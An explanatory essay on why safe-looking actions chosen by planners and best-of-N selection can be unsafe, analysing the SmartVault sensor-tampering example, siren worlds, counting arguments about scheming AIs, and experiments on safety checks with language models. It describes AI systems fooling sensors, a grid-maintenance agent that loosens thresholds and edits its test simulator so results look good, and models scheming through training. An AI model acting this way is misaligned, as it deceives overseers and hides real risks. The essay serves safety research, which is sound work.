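# Adversarial pressure and the share of apparently safe actions that are unsafe

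## Choosing actions by their predicted consequences

Some AI systems consider many possible actions, predict what each would lead to, discard those whose predicted results look unsafe, and carry out one of the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this model-based planning. No safety test is perfect, so some unsafe actions usually pass, and they may make up anywhere from a tiny part to most of the actions that pass. The chance that the system carries out an unsafe action can differ from this share, because a system that searches hard does not pick at random among the actions that pass.

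### The planning loop

In each round, a *planner* proposes an action or a sequence of actions. A *predictor*, typically a model trained on recorded experience, forecasts what would follow, including what cameras and other sensors would show. A *check* then passes or rejects the forecast. The check may be a person watching a predicted video, a fixed rule, a sensor reading or a learned safety model. A score ranks the actions that pass, and the planner selects from the ranking. An action that passes the check is *apparently safe*, whether or not it is actually safe.

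*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the loop with a thought experiment. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators, meant to protect a diamond from thieves. Its owner does not know how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actuator commands, and outputs the footage that would follow. People can understand some sequences directly. Many are far too complicated, but a person can still watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond stays in place. Another model learns to imitate these judgements, and the planner looks for sequences whose predicted video this model rates highly.

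The weakness of this approach is that people can judge the predicted video but not the plan. A plan too complicated to follow might swap the diamond for a replica or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look the same as if the diamond were safe.

Christiano and colleagues simplify the problem by having the system commit to all its actions at once, with no chance to observe and replan, and by asking the reader to imagine a brute-force search. They also use one human judgement as both check and score. Many working systems separate the two, which makes it easier to see where errors enter. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a version used with language models. The system draws N candidate responses, a safety model filters out some of them, and a reward model selects the highest-scoring response that remains.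 If none remains, the system returns nothing. This version needs no predictor because the safety model is applied to the response itself.

Planners for robots and simulated agents often repeat the loop many times for a single decision. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, test one such planner, the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 action sequences and uses the predictor to forecast where each leads. It then keeps the 30 whose forecasts come closest to a picture of the goal, fits a distribution to them, and samples the next 300 from that distribution. After 30 iterations, the planner returns the mean of the distribution as its plan.

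The SmartVault already has one safeguard, which is that it judges predicted futures by its current standard. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) calls this current-RF optimization ("RF" stands for reward function). Such a system should have no incentive to rewrite its future standard, because the rewrite would gain it nothing under the current one. But this doesn't protect the cameras, because the current standard is still applied only to predicted footage, and footage of a replica scores as high as footage of the diamond.

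### Wrong forecasts and fooled sensors

An unsafe action can pass if the predictor gets its results wrong. Tian and colleagues found many failures of this kind in a simulated task called Wall, in which an agent must go through a door between two rooms. Their predictor was DINO-WM, a publicly released world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change as an agent acts). In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. Across the task, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems for which the planner had found a working plan at some iteration.

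Tian and colleagues traced the failures to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the true change in position for each action, so the planner chose actions that were too large. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the failure rate fell from 52% to 5%. A failure here means missing a target in a simulator, which is far from harm, but it is relevant because the planner chose actions that the model wrongly predicted would succeed.

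*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason to expect such errors. World models usually learn from expert behaviour, whereas a planner chooses actions solely to improve its objective. The planner therefore often proposes action sequences unlike anything in the training data, and the model predicts their outcomes poorly. Small errors also accumulate because the model bases each new prediction on its earlier ones.

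The other fault, *sensor tampering*, can occur even with a flawless predictor. It means making measurements show a good outcome without bringing the outcome about. For example, the model may correctly predict that a camera will show a diamond, but only because someone has put a picture in front of the camera. A better predictor would just forecast the misleading footage more accurately. Christiano and colleagues hope instead to train the model to report the tampering, reasoning that it could hardly predict the footage correctly without representing what produced it.

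Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into short Python programs so that readers can see the fault line by line. The vault is a list that initially holds a Diamond object. Some lines of code act as a protector and others as a robber. The program then measures three things: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector's code had already overwritten the functions that report shine and description. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, and use "real positive" for cases where the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

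More sensors make tampering harder, but they can be fooled too. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a small grid world with two cameras that report colour and a pressure plate that reports weight. A robot can trap a robber, or it can push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and let something of the right weight end up on the plate. If both plans produce the same readings, the readings give no basis for choosing the honest one. Christiano and colleagues count even a human inspector who visits the vault as a sensor, and in their worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. They accept that using many independent sensors is sensible, but doubt that it would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also dislike a situation in which the owner must keep adding cameras to protect the diamond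 from the vault's own AI.

### How large the unsafe share is

An action is safe or unsafe, and the check passes or rejects it. The *unsafe share* is the proportion of unsafe actions among those that pass. It is defined only for a given *base distribution*, the distribution from which the planner draws candidate actions before any selection.

Let u be the fraction of unsafe actions in the base distribution, f the fraction of unsafe actions that the check passes, and s the fraction of safe actions that it passes. Bayes' rule then gives

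unsafe share = u·f / (u·f + (1 − u)·s)

Suppose that a check passes 2% of unsafe actions and 90% of safe ones. The table shows the results of applying this check to 100,000 candidate actions, first when 1% of them are unsafe and then when 99% are. The rates are invented for illustration.

| | 1% of candidates unsafe | 99% of candidates unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, passed | 89,100 | 900 |
| Safe, rejected | 9,900 | 100 |
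| Unsafe, passed | 20 | 1,980 |
| Unsafe, rejected | 980 | 97,020 |
| Unsafe share of those passed | about 0.02% | about 69% |

The check is the same in both columns. Among the actions that pass, the odds of unsafe to safe equal u/(1 − u) multiplied by f/s, and f/s is 1/45 here. The check therefore cuts the odds by a factor of 45, whatever the value of u. That is ample when safe candidates outnumber unsafe ones, but once there are more than 45 unsafe candidates for each safe one (u above about 97.8%), most of the actions that pass are unsafe.

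Making a check stricter does not by itself lower the unsafe share of the actions it passes. A check that passes 1% of unsafe actions and 45% of safe ones lets through half as many actions as one that passes 2% and 90%, but the unsafe share is the same.

For the SmartVault, the right-hand column may be nearer the mark. A determined robber takes the diamond unless the system stops him, so most action sequences are unsafe simply because they fail to stop him. Christiano and colleagues give an example with numbers. For some set of inputs, the system has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond then looks safe in 2% of cases, and in half of those it is gone. (They concede that 1% would be unrealistically high for random actions.)

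They then add an innocuous-looking feature X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which happens to be a step towards corrupting the camera. Given X, the chance of tampering is 49%, while the chance of stopping the robber is still 1%. By Bayes' rule, about 49 in 50 of the safe-looking outcomes are now false. The proportion of unsafe actions has hardly changed, but f, the pass rate for unsafe actions, has risen from about 1% to about 49%. Because f is an average over whichever unsafe actions turn up, a check will pass a much larger share of unsafe actions than its designers measured if the planner comes to favour actions with feature X.

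For the same reason, the unsafe share in one data set is a poor guide to the share in another. In the untrusted part of the vault programs' training data, 40% of cases are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so a fifth of the cases with all measurements positive are fake. Roger and colleagues chose that proportion. In the validation set they raised fake positives to 40% of all cases because they wanted many of them for scoring, and they remarked that they would not expect fake positives to be common in reality. It is much harder to estimate how common such cases would be for a real planner, which depends partly on how difficult tampering with the measurements is compared with doing the task. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if tampering is easier, developers may inadvertently build powerful systems that find creative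 ways to corrupt their measurements.

### Existence, share and selection

People who worry about apparently safe actions may be asking whether any unsafe action passes the check, what share of the passing actions is unsafe, or how likely the planner is to choose an unsafe action that passes.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposes estimating the probability that a network violates a stated safety property under a stated distribution of inputs. One of its examples is a network that gives an unmanned aircraft steering advice to avoid a second aircraft. Formal verification checks whether any input in a given range causes a violation. Finding one does not show how common violations are, and proving that there are none can take a great deal of computation and does not scale to the size of many networks in use. Webb and colleagues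 argue that most applications can tolerate some small risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a threshold. Violations are often so rare that plain random sampling would need an impractical number of trials, and much of the paper is about ways to avoid this problem.

The *selection risk* is the probability that the planner chooses an unsafe action that passed the check. It depends on how the planner chooses as well as on the share of passing actions that are unsafe. Suppose exactly one of a million passing actions is unsafe. If the planner picks at random, the selection risk equals the unsafe share, one in a million. If it examines all of them and picks the one with the highest score, the risk is 100% when the unsafe action scores highest and zero otherwise. Wachi and colleagues use one symbol for the unsafe share before ranking and a separate probability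 for the response that the system returns.

Many loose arguments in this area confuse one question with another. Tampering can be possible without being likely, and a powerful planner can be unsafe even if few of the apparently safe actions in random tests are unsafe.

### Three ways of choosing

The simplest planner draws candidates independently from the base distribution and takes the first that passes. Its selection risk exactly equals the unsafe share, because a rejected candidate has no effect on the next draw. With the check in the table, the risk is about 0.02% in one case, where the planner needs slightly more than one draw on average, and about 69% in the other, where it needs about 35. The number of draws does not affect the risk.

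A planner can also draw N candidates and choose the highest-scoring one that passes the safety check. N is one measure of *search pressure*, meaning how strongly selection favours high-scoring candidates. If scores are unrelated to safety, the selection risk (the chance that the chosen action is unsafe) still equals the unsafe share of passing actions. If the highest-scoring actions are disproportionately unsafe, the risk can rise far above that share as N grows.

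The remaining way is to find or build actions because they exploit an error in the check or the predictor. This is *adversarial pressure*, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Agrawal and colleagues study planners that adjust a sequence of actions step by step in whatever direction improves the predicted result. Doing this with a learned model is known to produce adversarial inputs, which push the model into regions where its forecasts are badly wrong. The cross-entropy method lies between this and taking the best score, since each batch of candidates depends on what scored well in the previous batch. The base distribution then no longer describes what the planner proposes, so a pass rate measured on that distribution no longer applies to those proposals.

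The Alignment Research Center similarly distinguishes a planner that searches exhaustively or at random from one whose proposals carry an elevated risk of tampering. In its view, it seems much easier to build sensors that random actions cannot fool than sensors that a powerful AI cannot fool. But a useful planner does not propose random actions, and any method that proposes coherent plans will tend to raise the chance of successful tampering along with the chance of doing the task. It remains an open question whether designers can harden the sensors enough that a generally competent planner with no specific drive to tamper will fail to fool them.

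## Whether bad futures that look good outnumber good ones

If nobody can guarantee that a capable planner will leave the sensors alone, it matters how many of the plans that look good are bad. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, asked this about whole futures. He imagined a malicious superintelligent AI whose only job is to design future worlds, each with a route for bringing it about, and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve of a world, it comes into being. The AI must do everything else honestly, so it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to present.

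Such an AI would design a *siren world*, which seems irresistibly attractive on inspection but hides terrible features. In the planning loop, the check consists of the inspectors' values, their habits of following up a first impression, their summary measures and any tricks they have for finding out what is really going on. Armstrong argues that this check is far simpler than a universe, so there is plenty of room to hide suffering where no inspector will look.

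The malicious AI serves only to show that siren worlds are possible. These worlds are among the possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so an exhaustive search will reach them even if nothing in the system is malicious.

A *marketing world* is the world that does best at impressing the inspector, by any means. It need not contain a hidden evil, but it may be terrible in every other respect. Armstrong compares two superintelligences. One looks after people who are independently happy and does not compel them, and the other runs a population of puppets that can act out any feeling. If an outside observer scores both worlds on a scale that both AIs know, the AI with the puppets is better placed to get the higher score. Adding more checks does not help when the search is full. If the inspectors use a summary measure, then an automated test, then a quick look by a person, the search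 will find worlds that pass all three.

Armstrong concedes that good worlds should be far more common than siren worlds. It seems easier to be happy than to be miserable and pretend, and a siren world must contain both the bad things and a vast apparatus to conceal them. A person who chose at random among the top contenders might well get a good world. Armstrong doesn't think this makes a full search safe, because the search would also cover marketing worlds, which put all their effort into looking good. People in a happy world don't spend their days displaying their happiness to possible observers, so a marketing world can outrank a good one, however many good worlds there are.

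### The dispute over proportion

A commenter on the post could not see why a narrower search, one that keeps only very high-scoring worlds, should turn up a larger proportion of bad ones. Small pieces of a large set of worlds have, on average, the same proportion of acceptable worlds as the whole set. Armstrong replied that the sample needs to contain at least one acceptable world and no siren or marketing world, since one of those would score highest, and that the proportion is irrelevant. For example, he supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive.

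At those frequencies, a random sample of 10¹¹⁰ worlds should contain about ten billion acceptable worlds and almost certainly no deceptive ones. The results for other sample sizes follow.

| Worlds sampled | Acceptable worlds expected | Chance of at least one deceptive world |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁰ | about 63% |
| 10¹²¹ | 10²¹ | over 99.99% |

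The unsafe share is about one in 10²⁰ in every row. As the commenter pointed out, that is the whole risk for someone who takes the first world that passes. Someone who takes the highest-ranked world faces the risk shown in the last column, if deceptive worlds always outrank acceptable ones. Even in the sample of 10¹¹⁰, this risk is ten billion times the unsafe share. The two were each right, but about different ways of choosing.

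Proportion does affect the range of safe sample sizes, though. That range is wide only because Armstrong assumed that deceptive worlds are 10²⁰ times rarer than acceptable ones. If the two were equally common, any sample large enough to probably contain an acceptable world would be just as likely to contain a deceptive one. Another commenter thought that deceptive worlds might be fairly common, because designers are more likely to get an AI's values slightly wrong than exactly right, and an AI with slightly wrong values could produce a world that resembles a siren world. In that case, even a random pick among the worlds that pass would be dangerous.

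The first commenter also questioned the assumption that deceptive worlds rank highest. If how good a world looks is uncorrelated with how good it is among worlds that pass, then the best-looking world is on average as good as any other that passes. This model is, if anything, pessimistic, because people design their criteria to track what they value. Another reader answered that the correlation may be positive across all worlds but negative among those that already look excellent. Real improvements are hard to find in a nearly perfect world, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy as before. This argument is an intuition, and the reader conceded that the best-looking world might still be very good.

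### A count needs a weighting

Armstrong's figures are frequencies in a random draw, so they depend on what one draws from. If there are infinitely many good futures and infinitely many bad ones, it is unclear what it would mean for one kind to outnumber the other. One can list the same futures with two bad ones after each good one, or with two good ones after each bad one, without leaving any out.

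A finite count has a similar problem, because the answer depends on how finely one divides the options. Suppose the vault has 120 switches. An honest plan needs 100 of them in particular positions, and the other 20 only control lamps in a corridor. A plan to fool the camera needs all 120 in particular positions. If every setting counts equally, the honest plan has about a million versions (2²⁰) and the dishonest plan has one. If the lamps instead matter only to the honest plan, the result reverses. Neither count shows which plan a planner is more likely to find.

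One alternative is to weight options by simplicity, halving an option's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. Armstrong's remark that concealment adds complexity fits this weighting. If a siren world takes 50 more bits to describe than a good one, its weight is lower by a factor of about 10¹⁵. But human values may need a very long description, and "whatever most impresses this inspector" might need only a short one, so simplicity could favour either kind of world.

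For a working system, options should be weighted by how often its planner would propose them. This can give a more favourable result than a uniform count. The commenter who questioned Armstrong noted that if people pick a random future *weighted by plausibility*, they implicitly include human preferences, since a future is more likely if people would work towards it. Armstrong's suggestion of considering only the roughly 33 million futures that follow from 25 real yes-or-no decisions benefits from the same effect.

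Bad futures can also make up a much larger share of those that look good. Armstrong made his suggestion on the condition that none of the decisions lead to an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval. Another reader described how this condition might fail. One of the decisions could be whether to buy shares in a small AI company whose product, years later, pursues some goal of its own. That product has a reason to make the future containing it look attractive, because it will exist only if someone chooses that future. The earlier example of a planner that comes to favour an innocuous-looking step towards corrupting the camera is a smaller case of this. The set of possible plans doesn't change, but the planner proposes the bad ones more often.

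### Whether faking is cheaper than succeeding

One of Armstrong's critics in the comments argued that faking a good outcome is usually harder than producing one, because the things people value tend to occur together. A society with few abortions will probably also have few unwanted pregnancies and less poverty. An engineer who asks for a fast, efficient car gets an aerodynamic one without having to ask. The critic thought it would be "more work, not less" to make a society that was full of crime but excellent on every measure people had thought to name.

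Armstrong replied that the world with the fewest abortions is one with no conceptions, or with no people. Many worlds may do well on two measures, but the world that does best on one need not do well on the other. He also suggested that an AI might need less data to win people's approval than to produce a good world. The critic objected that all this assumes a genie with no practical limits. I think the critic has the stronger argument for modest improvements to a society that people still run, and Armstrong has the stronger one for extreme improvements, where the planner controls most of what an inspector could see.

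Neither of them had measurements. But whoever is right about utopias, tampering does not necessarily get harder when success does. Stopping a robber gets harder as he becomes more skilled, while putting a picture in front of the vault's camera takes the same effort, so tampering becomes easier relative to success.

Let p be the fraction of candidate plans that do the job and q the fraction that only appear to. If the check passes both kinds and rejects everything else, the unsafe share of the plans that pass is q/(p + q). In the table, q stays at one in 10,000 while p falls as the job gets harder. The figures are invented for illustration.

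| Candidates that really succeed | Unsafe share | Average draws until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1% | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 99% | about 9,900 |
| none | 100% | 10,000 |

The check is the same in every row, but each time real success becomes ten times rarer, the odds that an apparent success is false become ten times higher. As real success becomes rarer, the search takes longer at first, but it never takes much more than 10,000 draws, because by then it has usually found a fake. The system's owner therefore gets little warning, since an impossible job looks about as hard as a one-in-a-million job.

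This argument assumes that faking success does not get harder as the task gets harder, which is sometimes false. If inspectors test a bridge by driving loaded lorries across it, a fake bridge also has to carry the lorries. The unsafe share rises with difficulty when the evidence of success is easy to produce without succeeding, as when a camera is used to check on a diamond.

### Criticism of counting arguments

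Arguments that bad options outnumber good ones have attracted much criticism. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives their general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys in some space, we will probably get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The conclusion depends heavily on whether there is such a reason.

The best-known example in AI concerns the goals of schemers, which are AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A very wide variety of goals could motivate a system to scheme, whereas the goals of a system that does not scheme must come from a more restricted range, so training might produce a schemer more easily. Carlsmith thinks some version of this argument underlies most of the others for expecting scheming. He also says a key way it can fail is by neglecting how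 far active selection can outweigh the greater variety of goals that lead to scheming. For instance, scheming takes extra reasoning, and training might select against systems that spend effort on it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that a similar counting argument would predict that neural networks overfit massively. Far more networks fit the training data and fail on new data than do well on both, but trained networks rarely fail in this way. They blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility equal weight when there is no known reason to favour any, which is known to give absurd results in many cases. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the reasoning to a creationist argument that nature could not have found a working protein at random, because hardly any of the possible amino acid sequences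 work. The creationist argument wrongly assumes that evolution picks sequences at random.

One reply to Belrose and Pope is that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers worked to find methods that prevent it. Before then, the fact that more possible networks overfit than generalize was a fair reason to expect overfitting, and researchers have no comparable record of preventing scheming.

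Developers discover overfitting by testing a network on data that they held back. No such test remains for a future that has already passed every known inspection, so developers may never learn that their methods produce bad ones. The critics are right that a raw count proves little, as Carlsmith had already conceded. But in their examples, selection favours the option that works, while a planner selects for passing the check and scoring well, which a deceptive future also does.

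### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information about human preferences selection would need to overcome an unfavourable count. In the paper's model, a designer has preferences over outcomes and gives an AI agent an objective that approximates them. The agent knows its environment thoroughly and carries out whatever policy maximises the objective. The objective depends only on outcomes, so it serves as both the check and the score.

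They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to keep outages low and pass periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to prevent damage. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The outage count and test results both look excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who knows about this failure can rule it out with a patch, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

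The bound uses three quantities.

- The baseline, b, describes a highly capable agent whose objective contains no information about the designer's preferences, such as a neural network with random weights. It is the agent's expected true reward plus half a standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be near zero, because such an agent would rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary.
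- The safety threshold, v, is the level of true reward below which they call the result catastrophic. It lies between b and the reward from a policy chosen with no information at all. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.
- The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome, a.

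Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least v, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

(1/a) × [v·log₂(v/b) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability v to one that lands heads with probability b. For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the divergence is about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the objective needs about 2.3 million bits.

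A simple case shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, the rest are unsafe, and all of them are divided at random into a million groups. The agent can reach only one group and will choose the outcome that the objective ranks highest in it. The designer does not know which group that is, so they have to prepare for all million. Raising the chance of a safe top choice from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group.

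The minimum of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices, and probably many more, since the theorem gives only a minimum. Collecting them would be a lot of work, but it is possible. The bound is proportional to 1/a, so an attainability of one in a billion would raise it to 2.3 billion bits. The baseline affects the bound much less. Lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bound only to about 9 million bits.

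Marklund and colleagues think that the real requirement is far larger. In the grid example, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one such record could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. But the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough, however long the record is. Terabytes would be needed only if safe records were an extremely small fraction of all conceivable records. This may be true if every conceivable record counts equally, since most would be noise, but then the result depends on that weighting. The theorem assumes a low baseline and calculates how many bits are needed to overcome it, so it does not establish that bad outcomes outnumber good ones.

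Its most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns that a blackout in one town is bad learns nothing about a blackout in the next town. Human preferences for different outcomes are related, and training a model on human judgements would be pointless if they weren't. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption. They divide the outcomes into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards for different groups. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable group. An agent reaches a group by bringing about any outcome in it, which may be much easier than bringing about a particular one. The bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to fewer than five if the agent could reach some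 group with an average probability of one half, such as the group of all outcomes in which the grid keeps running safely.

Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping is unlikely to help this much. They consider an environment without randomness in which similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so the bound does not fall. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If a group has 1,000 members, and each is attainable with a probability of one in a million independently of the others, the group's attainability is about one in a thousand and the bound is about 2,300 bits. Real outcomes presumably lie between these two cases, but the paper has no measurement of where. It also leaves open what happens when preferences about one group reveal something about another, as they usually do.

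The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the objective before learning which outcomes are reachable, and that the agent then maximises it fully (a third theorem deals with weaker optimisation). In the simple case, a designer who knew which of the million groups was reachable would need to supply information about only that group, and the minimum would be 2.33 bits. People who inspect a planner's proposed plans are closer to this designer's position, if they can tell from a predicted outcome whether it is safe.

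## How picking the highest score favours the check's mistakes

A planner that takes the first candidate to pass the check does not increase its risk by drawing more candidates. If it returns an action, its selection risk equals the unsafe share, whether the limit is ten draws or ten million. The limit affects only the chance that it returns nothing.

The result is the same for a planner that draws N candidates and picks at random among those that pass the check. Wachi and colleagues use this random pick as an experimental control to show what happens when a system draws more unsafe candidates but does not rank them. They mainly study a system that returns the highest-scoring response that passes, and they trace its risk to two sources. *Contamination* is the presence of unsafe options among those that the check admits. *Amplification* is the further rise in risk when the ranking favours those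 unsafe options over the safe ones.

### A rare mistake that becomes the usual choice

The clearest example in the paper, Corollary 4.3, is a system that can produce only two responses. With probability 1 − ε it produces a safe response, which passes the check and has a score of zero. With probability ε it produces an unsafe response. The check gives this one exactly the mark it needs to pass, and its score is ξ, a number slightly above zero. Since both responses pass, the system returns the unsafe one whenever it turns up at least once in N draws:

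selection risk = 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

The table gives the results for ε = 0.001.

| Candidates drawn (N) | Risk if the highest score wins | Risk if the first to pass wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 63% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | about 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

This system would look excellent in ordinary tests, because the check is wrong about only one response in a thousand. A tester who examined 1,000 random responses would have a 37% chance of seeing no unsafe one. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the scores, ξ√ε, can also be as small as one likes. A better check delays the problem but doesn't remove it. The risk reaches 1 − δ once N is at least ln(1/δ)/ε, so if the check admits a tenth as many unsafe responses, the system needs ten times as many draws to become equally dangerous.

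Wachi and colleagues built the example to be unfavourable, and making ξ slightly negative would reverse its result. The system would then return the unsafe response only when every draw produced it, which has a one-in-a-million chance with just two draws. The check admits the unsafe response equally often in both versions, so nobody can predict from the unsafe share alone whether more search will help or harm.

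### Comparing the highest scores

Real systems produce many different responses with many different scores. For any threshold t, let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the check and scores above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. Theorem 4.1 gives a lower and an upper bound on the selection risk for every N:

lower bound = (1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ

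upper bound = 1 − (1 − B(t))ᴺ + (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ

The lower bound is the probability that at least one unsafe candidate that passed the check has a score above t and no safe one does, since the winner must then be unsafe. If instead at least one safe candidate that passed has a score above t and no unsafe one does, the winner is safe, so the risk is at most one minus the probability of this event. Both bounds hold at every threshold, so t can be chosen separately for each to make it as tight as possible.

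For large N, the risk depends on the expected number of candidates of each kind above the threshold, N·A(t) and N·B(t). Theorem 4.2's condition for the risk to tend to 100% is that there is a threshold, which may rise with N, above which the expected number of safe candidates shrinks towards zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. Statisticians would say that the unsafe candidates have the *heavier upper tail*, meaning that as the threshold rises, they outnumber the safe candidates above it by an ever larger factor. Unsafe candidates can have the heavier tail even if they are very rare overall.

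### A simulated system

Wachi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulation in which 39% of candidates are safe and pass the check, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the check rejects the other 60%. So 2.5% of the candidates that pass are unsafe. Safe candidates that pass have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, so an accurate score would always be higher for a safe one. But the score contains random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

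In 5,000 trials at each value of N, the selection risk rose from 0.023 at N = 1 to 0.9996 at N = 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200, which is the reward of an unsafe candidate. When the system picked at random among the candidates that passed the check, the risk stayed near 0.025. The middle rows of this table are approximate values calculated from the same settings.

| N | Selection risk |
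|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | about 2% |
| 100 | about 14% |
| 1,000 | about 69% |
| 8,192 | 99.96% |

With 8,192 draws, about 3,200 safe candidates and 82 unsafe ones pass. The best safe score is typically about 1.5 and the best unsafe score about 2.6, because the unsafe candidates' errors are five times larger and only the largest error affects which candidate is picked. The expected number of candidates scoring above 1.7 is 0.011 for safe ones and 5.5 for unsafe ones, so the theorem guarantees a risk of at least 98.5%, close to the simulation's result.

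The risk hardly changes between N = 1 and N = 10. With so few draws, an unsafe candidate seldom appears, and when one does, a safe candidate usually scores higher. A developer who tested this system only with small N would have had no sign that the risk rises at larger N.

Two controls isolate the cause. When the researchers gave unsafe candidates the same error as safe ones, the risk fell to zero by N = 32. When they removed the unsafe candidates that pass the check, the risk was zero at every N. The risk also depended on the size of the unsafe candidates' errors. At N = 8,192, it was about 70% when those errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 and zero when they had a standard deviation of 0.2.

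The light tails of a normal distribution, which make extreme errors rare, don't help here because the theorem compares the unsafe candidates with the safe ones. The largest of N normal errors grows roughly in proportion to the standard deviation times the square root of ln N. The safe candidates' true advantage stays fixed at 0.6, while the unsafe candidates' advantage from lucky errors keeps growing slowly. Wachi and colleagues prove that the risk always tends to 100% if true rewards have a limited range and normal-like errors are larger for unsafe candidates.

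### The same test on language models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took adversarial prompts from three public collections for testing whether models give harmful answers. They kept 179 prompts for calibration and 714 for the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, wrote 256 responses to each prompt. The check was Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, and a response passed if its safety score was at least 0.95. The Beaver reward model ranked the responses that passed. The researchers used a separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections, to judge which responses were really unsafe. They averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the responses.

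With a single response, and so no ranking, 9.1% of the responses that passed the check were unsafe. Selecting the highest-scoring of 256 responses with the Beaver reward model raised this share to 13.4%. When the researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same responses, check decisions and safety labels, the share fell to 6.8%.

An unsafe response can win either because no safe response passes, or because some pass but the highest-scoring unsafe response outscores them all. The table shows the two cases separately, and the totals differ slightly because of rounding.

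| How an unsafe response won | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe response passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| It outscored every safe response | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Drawing more responses makes it more likely that a safe one is available, but it also gives unsafe responses more chances to rank first. The harm outweighed the benefit with Beaver but not with Skywork.

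The direction reversed because the two reward models give their highest scores to different kinds of responses. Among the responses that passed, unsafe ones were more likely than safe ones to get high Beaver scores. With Skywork, safe responses reached higher scores than unsafe ones did. The experiment doesn't show why the models differ, but one possible reason is that a safe answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, so a reward model that scores mostly on detail would give unsafe answers higher scores.

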